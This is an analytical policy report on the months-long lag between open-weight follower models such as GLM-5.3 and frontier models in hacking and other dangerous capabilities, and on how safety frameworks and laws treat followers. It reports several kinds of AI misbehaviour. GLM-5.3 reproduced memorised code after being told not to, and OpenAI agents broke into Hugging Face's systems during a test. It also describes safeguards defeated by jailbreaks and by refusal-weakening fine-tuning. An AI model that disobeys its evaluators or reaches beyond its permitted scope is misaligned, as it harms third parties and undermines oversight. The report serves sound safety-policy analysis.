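Independent and rival testers place GLM-5.3 closer to the older Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for Anthropic. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that on ExploitBench GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. On one of Anthropic's own benchmarks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none.

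If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, it took 4.2 months. The US government's CAISI made a similar estimate of around four months in September, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Lambert, who is sceptical of the alarm about open-weight models, also accepts the comparison, writing in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures".

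Anthropic is an interested party, because it sells closed models and a strong result for GLM-5.3 supports its case for restricting access to such capabilities. But it also had a commercial reason to play down a cheap competitor, and CAISI's estimate agrees with Anthropic's result.

Results from Irregular, a security research firm, are more mixed. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these violations occurred in separate evaluations, so they do not invalidate the three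 successes.

Memorised code is still a reason to be cautious about ExploitBench results, because the flaws it uses are all publicly known. But Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers, working with GLM-5.3, also found previously unknown flaws in a browser, which the model couldn't have recalled from its training data.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 with its announcement, but it held back those of GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed them by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai spent that time on evaluations with vetted security partners and then released the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The lag behind Mythos Preview grows from 4.2 to 4.7 months if it is measured to the planned release of the weights, around 28 August, instead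 of to the announcement. The extra two weeks this gave defenders are short compared with the lag itself.

### Why the hacking estimates differ

In October 2026 Epoch AI published its own estimate for GLM-5.3, using a version of the ECI that covers only hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index and matched the closed frontier's score from six to seven months earlier. The table lists this estimate with the others.

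| Source | Follower | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, internal | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | Hacking evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | GLM-5 | Length of task | 5.7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
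| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Combined hacking score | About 4 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench and The Last Ones | No figure; at least 3.3 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking assessment | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The spread comes partly from the models, because the table covers several followers at different points in the saw-tooth pattern, and partly from the tasks. In the same institute's tests of GLM-5.2, the lag was almost three months longer on long exercises than on short ones.

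CAISI and Epoch AI assessed the same model, GLM-5.3, so their disagreement needs another explanation. The large jump in closed models' capabilities between February and April may account for most of it. An evaluator who finds GLM-5.3 as good as the April models gets a lag of four months, while one who finds it slightly worse has to compare it with the February models and gets six. A small difference in score would then change the lag by two months or more, as it did when GLM-5.1 scored just below GPT-5 on the general index.

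The end date could also matter. April to October is six months, so the two estimates would agree if Epoch AI counted up to the week it published rather than to GLM-5.3's release. If it counted to the release, I would put more weight on CAISI's figure for building attacks specifically, because Anthropic's tests also found GLM-5.3 ahead of Opus 4.6.

The lag in hacking is not consistently longer or shorter than the lag in general capability. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for hacking (six to seven months) than for general capability (four months, or six under its strict rule). These differences are no larger than the uncertainty in the estimates.

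The Decoder suggested that followers would lag further behind in hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, which leaves followers little to distil. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out less than a month after that article and did much better than Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same benchmark. The filters may have slowed Moonshot, but they did not stop Z.ai from catching up with an April model by August.

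The newest comparison comes from Vals AI, which built two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, summarising a report in WIRED, says a restricted version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached 81% of objectives and a DeepSeek model reached 73%. On the harder network, OpenAI's model reached 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's reached 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. These scores can't be converted into a lag in months, but they again show the follower further behind on the longer and more complicated exercise.

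### Leaders and followers have different safeguards

The public versions of the leading American models refuse many hacking requests, so CAISI switched off some of their safeguards for its capability tests. Followers' models usually refuse fewer. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten longer exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

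Z.ai did more to prevent misuse of GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that it uses systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. In Anthropic's simulated tests, however, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those of the Claude models. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks.

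Some of this difference would remain even if followers tried harder. UK AISI points out that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. Users can also alter the model. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and that the model kept most of its normal abilities.

The best tool available to someone without authorised access to a leader's full hacking capabilities may therefore be a follower's model, even one several months behind. In that case, the lag is roughly how long defenders have before a capability reaches people the leading companies would have turned away.

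### Biology

There seems to be no published estimate of how many months followers trail in dangerous biological capabilities. Evaluators have instead measured how readily the models answer sensitive biological questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered them more often, and in more detail, than the American models, but less often than other Chinese models.

These results are weak evidence about a lag, because CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. A weak model that answers everything would look worse on this test than a strong model that refuses, although the strong one would be more dangerous if someone removed its safeguards.

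General science tests are the nearest substitute for a measure of dangerous capabilities, and they show a small gap. On FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI measured 74.5% for GLM-5.2, 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview, each with a margin of error of about three points. DeepSeek V4 Pro earlier scored slightly higher on the test than Opus 4.6, which was two months old. Followers may be only a few months behind in scientific knowledge. But short-answer questions from science competitions do not test whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work, which is more relevant to safety policy.

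The lag in that practical skill could be longer than in hacking. Followers can practise hacking on simulated systems that check the result automatically, but laboratory procedures are harder to check. Leaders' models also refuse sensitive biological questions more often, which leaves followers less material to distil. Both explanations are guesses, and nobody appears to have measured this lag.

### Long autonomous tasks

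The closest thing to a measured lag on long tasks in general is Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, which it fitted to METR's time horizons. Those horizons come mostly from software work, so they measure the length of programming jobs a model can finish, not whether it could run a project or keep itself going without supervision.

KrASIA reports an independent result that looks even better for followers. GLM-5.3, running inside Anthropic's Claude Code software, ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects. GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so GLM-5.3 was a little over two months behind, counting from the release of the first better model.

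That estimate is probably too short. A ranking includes only the models its organisers have tested, so a missing closed model would make the follower look closer to the frontier. GLM-5.3 also did clearly worse than Fable 5, with an average rank of 4.50 against 2.88. On UK AISI's simulated networks, which require long planning as well as hacking skill, GLM-5.2 lagged by almost seven months.

The lag for long autonomous work therefore plausibly ranges from about two months in programming to seven in hacking exercises. None of these tests measures whether a model could do AI research without supervision, and there seems to be no published lag for that either.

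## Which safety policies depend on being below the frontier?

Hardly any company or lawmaker openly exempts followers, and none of the rules described here mentions a lag in months. Trailing the frontier matters indirectly, because a developer may have to run its full safety tests only if a new model is better than certain other models, passes a fixed score or took enough compute to train. The developer nearly always takes these measurements itself.

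METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published a safety framework by December 2025. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and nine companies that usually trail them: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Naver from South Korea. The list doesn't include Mistral or any Chinese developer. For Mistral and the Chinese developers, a test of frontier status matters mainly if it is part of a law.

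Four followers' frameworks show the range of tests in use: Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The table groups them by type of test, along with the EU's AI Act and voluntary Code of Practice, and California's law on frontier models. Some appear more than once because they combine several tests.

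| Type of test | Company frameworks | Laws and codes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other models | Meta, Microsoft, arguably Amazon | EU AI Act, EU Code of Practice |
| Compute threshold | Meta, Microsoft | EU AI Act, California |
| Absolute capability threshold | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Magic | |
| No stated test | xAI | |

### Meta's old and new definitions

Until April 2026, Meta defined frontier AI as models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". By that definition, a follower's model is never a frontier model, however dangerous it is. Meta replaced the definition on 7 April, the day before it released Muse Spark. Muse Spark scored about six points below the leading model on the ECI, so the old definition probably would not have covered it.

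Meta now treats a model as frontier AI if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is reasonably likely to be more capable, in an area of catastrophic risk, than Meta's "existing models or the most advanced models".
- It is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe if nobody added safeguards.
- Meta used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

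Comparing a new model with Meta's own earlier ones makes the biggest difference, because a company's next flagship is normally better than its last. Muse Spark was far ahead of Llama 4, so it counts as frontier AI under the new wording even though it trailed OpenAI's best model. However, the "or" in the wording could mean that a model has to beat both groups. In that case, a Meta model that trails its rivals would count only because of its compute or its similarity to a model Meta already considers dangerous.

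Meta also changed its standard for judging a model's risk. Under the earlier version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, such as a devastating cyberattack. It now mainly assesses whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta defines the first as being the essential controlling factor in an outcome and the second as being a material factor. If a Meta model could help criminals break into company networks, but they could get equally good help from a rival's model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable the attacks, though it could contribute substantially to them.

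The old standard therefore favoured followers, and the new one mostly does not. The old standard remains in one part of Meta's highest risk level, the part covering models that uniquely enable a scenario and whose risk Meta cannot reduce. Meta also softened the consequences of its ratings. A high risk rating used to mean "Do not release" and now means that Meta may deploy the model with sufficient safeguards. A critical rating used to mean "Stop" and now allows development to continue under similar conditions.

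### What counts as help an attacker already has

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reviewed the thresholds for biological weapons in developers' safety frameworks. It found that most were slight variations on one test of how much a model helps an attacker compared with other available resources. If those resources include other companies' AI models, a follower's model is more likely to stay below the threshold, because attackers may already have access to one as good.

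Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons may depend on which AI models are already public. A model reaches the threshold if it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, by giving help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Amazon gives internet search as an example of an existing tool, but does not explain whether a downloadable AI model is also one. This could matter for Ergo, because Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beats Ergo on three public benchmarks, about a month before Amazon released Ergo. If Kimi counts as a tool, Amazon has to consider only what Ergo adds to it, but if only tools like search engines count, Ergo's position relative to other models makes no difference.

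Microsoft is more explicit. When it judges how dangerous a model is, it may consider how much the model helps beyond the tools and information people can already get, "including currently available open-weights models". The comparison is with the best open-weight model, which is usually several months behind the frontier, so a Microsoft model could trail the leaders and still add to the risk. Microsoft could use this clause to argue for a lower rating, but it is only one consideration in an overall judgement, so being behind does not lower the rating automatically.

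Meta's framework uses two baselines that treat existing AI models differently. An outcome is in scope only if nobody could currently bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". It therefore stays in scope even if rival AI models already make it possible. But in the uplift studies Meta describes, which compare people who have the model with people who do not, the control group may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. A follower's model could show little uplift simply because the control group had a better model. Meta could avoid this problem by running some studies with a control group that has no AI.

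### Microsoft's benchmark screen

Microsoft decides in stages which models need thorough testing. It first screens every model covered by the frontier-model rules of the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act or New York's RAISE Act. Microsoft adopted this scope in February 2026, when it revised its framework to match the regulations.

The screen uses benchmarks of general skills that Microsoft regards as precursors of dangerous ones. These general skills include scientific and mathematical reasoning, software engineering and tool use. If a model shows "frontier capabilities", Microsoft tests it for the dangerous abilities, using fine-tuning and better software to bring out its full performance. It then rates the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. Other models stay under the company's general rules for responsible AI.

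Microsoft gives no score at which a model shows frontier capabilities, but it says the best models should typically score below 70% on the benchmarks it chooses. None of the nine benchmarks that CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro would clearly qualify, because GPT-5.5 scored 71% or more on every one. Microsoft therefore has to keep replacing its tests with harder ones. If it also takes "frontier" to mean close to the current leaders, the threshold rises each time the leaders improve. A model that would have needed thorough testing in 2025 might then not need it in 2026, although it would be just as dangerous.

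Microsoft repeats the screen at least every six months for models in scope, which should catch some of the gains from better software and further training. But it screens a model adapted from an existing one only if the fine-tuning took more than a third of the original model's training compute. If another company built the original and its training compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed roughly that much compute to train all of DeepSeek-V3. Post-training alone can bring large gains, as DeepSeek reports for V4-Flash, and may take far less compute.

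### Fixed capability thresholds, and none

A threshold that depends only on what the model can do applies to followers and leaders alike. Meta gives the most detail on its threshold for hacking. It first gives the model simple challenges, each with a single target and few defences, and measures the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If that probability is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates the hacking risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, it provisionally rates the risk as high and holds back deployment until it has run more realistic tests.

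This is a lower bar than it sounds. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which reaches 75% when p is only about 13%. A follower that can solve simple challenges one time in seven would therefore go on to the harder tests, whatever the leaders can do by then.

The thresholds for automated AI research are also absolute. Microsoft rates a model as critical if it can automate the whole AI research and development process at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Amazon's threshold is a model that can replace human researchers and build dangerous frontier models by itself. Magic's is a fixed score on a coding benchmark, which a follower will also reach in time. But before applying any of these thresholds, a company must decide that a model is a frontier model. Amazon's policy refers to its "frontier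 models" without defining the term, which leaves that decision to Amazon.

xAI commits to no threshold at all in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. It promises to develop and release a model only if the risks are acceptable, and refers to "risk tiers" for each kind of risk without setting them out. In December 2025, in an earlier version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company had still described quantitative thresholds as part of the policy. An outsider cannot tell from the newer text whether Grok's distance from the frontier influences xAI's decisions.

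The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, similarly found in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker.

### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and companies can meet those duties by following the Code of Practice. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* say in an accompanying statement that the core of the legal test is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act also presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

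A strict reading of the capability test would exclude every follower, and even a leader's second-best model. The drafters evidently meant something looser, because they named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. Their explanation gives no limit, such as a number of points or months, on how far behind a model can be and still count.

The compute line is much easier to apply, but the drafters worried that it would cover too many models. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the line within a few years. They asked the European Commission to consider raising it, to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, and to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. Followers would benefit most from these changes, since they would presumably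 develop most of the models above the line.

California's law sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, according to TensorFeed, a website that covers the AI industry. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That condition doesn't depend on a model's rank, so it would spare a small company with the best model in the world from those duties, but not a rich follower such as Meta, Amazon or Microsoft.

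The next table applies both compute lines to six models, using Epoch AI's estimates and its May 2026 scores.

| Model | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-Max | 144.9 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
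| Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

Neither threshold separates strong models from weak ones. GPT-4 is above the EU's threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although Kimi scores 22 points higher. Only Grok 4 is above California's, although GPT-5 scores higher. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so it may be above 10²⁶. Epoch AI is more confident in its estimates for the Chinese open-weight models in the table. The EU presumption would probably miss these models, even though they came out within months of closed models that it covers.

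### DeepSeek V4 Pro under two tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro is the hardest model to classify. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold. But even the smallest margin of error Epoch AI uses is a factor of 3 either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁵. If the error is equally likely to go in either direction, there is almost an even chance that the model is above the threshold.

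DeepSeek presumably knows how much compute it used to train the model, or can calculate it. Under the AI Act, providers notify the Commission when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, so the process starts with the company's own count. Epoch AI's estimate is so close to the EU threshold that the result could depend on whether DeepSeek included a discarded training run or some late fine-tuning. The model is clearly below California's threshold, because the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than ten for the model to reach it.

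The result of the capability test depends even more on who measures. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, in which case it does not match the most advanced models. DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of only two months, so a regulator relying on them could reasonably place V4 Pro in the leading group. DeepSeek would therefore have a stronger case for lighter duties if it accepted CAISI's results rather than its own.

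If CAISI and Epoch AI are both right, the EU presumes that GPT-5 carries systemic risk but does not presume this of V4 Pro, which is about as capable. Yet anyone can download V4 Pro's weights, while GPT-5 is available only through OpenAI. Compute is a reasonable early warning for companies advancing the frontier, but it works badly for followers, which can reach the same ability later with a fraction of the compute.

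Under the comparison that Meta adopted in April 2026, V4 Pro would count as a frontier model because it was almost certainly more capable than DeepSeek's earlier models. Its compute and the size of the leaders' lead would not matter. Under Meta's previous definition, it would not have counted by either CAISI's figures or DeepSeek's.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU Code also applies a comparison to models already subject to the systemic-risk duties. Signatories must let independent outside evaluators test their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, for companies that cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts and for models "already proven comparably safe". The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies need not publish summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe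 or safer".

A follower usually can't justify less scrutiny of its model by pointing out that a leader has already released a more capable one without disaster. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, explains that the earlier model must already have been shown to comply with the Code. The company must also show that the two models perform comparably on benchmarks and are similar in other ways, such as their architecture. Companies typically have that information only about their own models. Mistral, for instance, cannot inspect the architecture of GPT-5.5.

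In practice, the clause is therefore most useful to a company, leader or follower, that releases a smaller or slightly changed version of its own model. An open-weight reference model would remove part of the obstacle because anyone can examine its architecture, but its developer would still have to show that it complied with the Code.

The method behind the clause is common in the industry. The Frontier Model Forum calls it relative capability assessment in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer infers a new model's risk by comparing it with models that have already been evaluated. For example, if the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one that evaluators judged safe, the developer may infer that the new model is safe too.

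That inference is only as reliable as the scores. Inflated results on public tests are fairly harmless here, because they make a follower's model look more dangerous than it is. Poor elicitation is a bigger problem, because it can make a model look weaker than the reference model and so exempt it from further testing. The developer also has a reason to try harder when producing scores for a launch than for a safety assessment. A regulator could check for this by asking for both sets of results.

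### Leaders that watch their competitors

A leading developer can also make its commitments depend on its competitors' position, as Anthropic did in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This reverses the usual follower's exemption, because the strictest duty applies only to a company that is well ahead. A follower with the same rule would never have to pause, because it has no lead. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic in July to reverse changes it had made in version 3.0.

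## Does "below the frontier" last long enough to justify lighter policies?

The strongest followers probably don't trail by long enough to justify lighter policies. Most careful estimates put them four to eight months behind, which is long enough to test a model and add basic safeguards, but not for slower work such as repairing the software that a new model can break into. The case for lighter policies is stronger for developers that trail by more than a year, provided somebody keeps checking that they still do.

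### The case for going easier on followers

Suppose a company releases a model that is as good at hacking as a rival's model from six months ago. Attackers gain little from the new model, because the rival's customers have had that ability for half a year and the rival has since released something better. The rival has already tested a model of this strength, and defenders have had six months to adjust. Full testing would take the follower time and money and reveal little new. It might even push a small company out of the market, leaving fewer companies in control of the technology.

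Amazon's Ergo fits this argument well because the weights of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro were already public. Raschka gives Ergo 323 points on the Progress Index and Kimi K3.1 Pro 337, a gap of about three months. Anyone who wanted to run a strong model without supervision could already use a better one, so Ergo probably added little danger, at least if its dangerous skills are in line with its general ability.

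Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories regularly publish open-weight models in return for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese models and safe enough to publish, a range the think tank calls narrow. Although it argues for openness, it also wants independent risk evaluations before each release.

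### Does a follower add anything new?

A follower's model adds little risk only if attackers can use the stronger model just as freely. In hacking they could not, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. About four months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model of similar ability, and soon let anyone download its weights. GLM-5.3 was behind the frontier, but it was much better than what criminals could use before.

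A follower's model can also add risk by being cheap. UK AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated company network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If attackers can already get dangerous help from a closed model, an open one adds less risk. But a company can fix a closed model when it learns of a jailbreak, while nobody can recall published weights. The Grok result also suggests that keeping a follower's model closed doesn't make it safe if its developer hasn't put enough effort into the safeguards.

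A follower's model should therefore be compared with the best model that attackers can already use with safeguards as weak as the follower's. Ergo trailed such a model, while GLM-5.3 was probably the best one when it came out. Under this rule, the first company to publish a dangerous model needs the full set of tests, and later companies with weaker models have a good case for lighter ones. But a single careless release lowers the standard for every later company.

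### What testing costs

There seems to be no published figure for what a full set of safety tests costs a small developer, but individual tests are cheap to run. UK AISI makes ten attempts at its network exercise, which at its estimated prices would cost $460 for GLM-5.2 and about $12 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Building a realistic test costs more. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 attack web browsers. They spent more than $100,000 on computing to attack Firefox, including setting up the test environment, and around $100,000 on Chrome. Together that is between 1% and 4% of the estimated $5 million to $24 million cost of a final training run the size of DeepSeek-V3.2's. The larger expense is probably paying people, such as security specialists or the participants in a study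 of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory.

The strongest followers can afford this. According to CAISI, Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026. Meta and Amazon are far richer. Some developers are small, but that is a reason to go easier on companies with little money, as California's law does for its heaviest duties, not on a rich company whose model is in fifth place.

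Lighter rules would not speed followers up much either. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1–2%. If that means a 2% loss of effective compute, the formula linking compute to lag gives a change of one to three days. The loss could be larger for a small developer, since some testing costs don't depend on company size.

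### When does the follower reach the danger threshold?

Suppose the frontier crosses some danger threshold at time T. A follower with a lag of L crosses it at T + L. If the follower needs N months to notice that the threshold is near and S months to build safeguards, an exemption is safe only when

N + S < L

With a lag of four months, a company that notices after one month and needs two to build its safeguards has a month to spare. If it notices after three months, it is a month late.

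OpenAI's safety framework, which rates models as High or Critical in several areas of risk, provides real dates for T. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. Its first model rated High in biology was ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, and its first rated High in hacking was GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model rated Critical in hacking. The table adds lags of four and eight months to these dates.

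| Threshold | OpenAI's first model | T | T + 4 months | T + 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High in biology | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 |
| High in hacking | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Critical in hacking | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January 2027 | May 2027 |

Only the second row has a direct check. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, 131 days after GPT-5.3-Codex, and UK AISI found that the two did about equally well on narrow hacking tasks. The four-month estimate was therefore right to within about two weeks. GLM-5.2 was further behind on long exercises, so a stricter comparison would use GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, six months after GPT-5.3-Codex. Either way, a follower caught up before the eight-month date.

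However, a model could match another on UK AISI's tasks without meeting OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, so models may not have reached that threshold until after February. If so, a follower that started work in February would have had more time than it needed.

There is only a rough guide to the lag in biology. By a strict count, open-weight models overtook o3 (released April 2025) in January 2026 and GPT-5 (released August 2025) in April 2026. ChatGPT agent came out between o3 and GPT-5. If skill in biology rises with general capability, followers reached ChatGPT agent's level six to nine months after its release, between January and April 2026, but nobody has confirmed this.

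The Critical dates are still to come. The chip shortage may delay the next large models from Z.ai and Moonshot into 2027, so the May date looks more likely than the January one. But GLM-5.3 was not a new large model, and a smaller update could be enough again.

OpenAI went from the High threshold to the Critical threshold in hacking in about seven months. A follower with a constant lag reaches both thresholds later, but still has only about seven months between them. If it uses the lag to postpone work on High safeguards, it may still be working on them when it needs the Critical ones.

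### How long do safeguards take to build?

Dated evidence is scarce, but several cases give an idea of the range.

| Task | Who did it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary hacking tests of Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Published 7 days after the model's release |
| Wider tests of GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Published 22 days after release |
| Hacking tests of GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Published 34 days after the announcement |
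| Testing and strengthening GLM-5.3's safeguards | Z.ai | 2 weeks |
| Stronger controls after a security incident | OpenAI | Still holding a model back after 4 months |

Evaluations fit easily within a four-month lag. But the institutes could work this quickly because they had already built their tests, and a developer starting from nothing would need longer.

Z.ai's two weeks would fit too, but Anthropic's researchers still got past the safeguards most of the time. So two weeks is a guide to how long a company may be willing to wait, not to how long effective safeguards take.

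The best evidence that the work can take longer comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, during a hacking test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since restructured its internal research systems, cut off live internet access for frontier training and extended monitoring to all internal uses in which a model has tools. On 18 November, four months after the incident, OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own standards, and it acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases. OpenAI is one of the richest companies in the field, and a follower with fewer specialists would probably take longer. But OpenAI was working out many of these measures for the first time, and a follower can copy them. It also had to contain models that had misbehaved, which is a different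 problem from preventing customer misuse.

Some work would take longer still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes that slowing down could give researchers "an extra year or two" to work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This is not a measured duration, but if it is roughly right, no leading follower currently lags by long enough for this work. There seem to be no dated figures for upgrades that protect a model's weights against theft.

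For an open-weight follower, S may have no finite value, because the developer gives up control over access when it publishes the weights, and skilled users can undo the model's refusals. UK AISI thinks that combining several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk, though no current approach guarantees safety. The relevant period is then the time everyone else needs to prepare for the model.

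### What defenders did with a four-month head start

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks developers may have to slow down to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with trusted defenders, is the best test so far of how much hardening is possible within a follower's lag. The defenders' head start lasted a little over four months. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

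But finding a flaw protects nobody until the fix reaches users, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament and colleagues tested this with GLM-5.3 on Firefox, because Mozilla publishes Firefox security fixes before shipping them to users. Using only information that was public when each version came out, the model built a successful attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. If a user visited a malicious website, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

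The experiment has limits. The attacks on the newest versions also depended on a second flaw that was not public. The researchers reported it, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make such attacks harder. Their attempts on Chrome failed, but they do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better open-weight models. They also had expert knowledge and a large research budget, although they tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker.

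Still, the result changes what defenders need the lag for. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Once a follower has this ability, software companies will always have to deliver repairs faster than attackers can exploit them. The lag is therefore useful mainly as time to change how they release software, for example by keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship.

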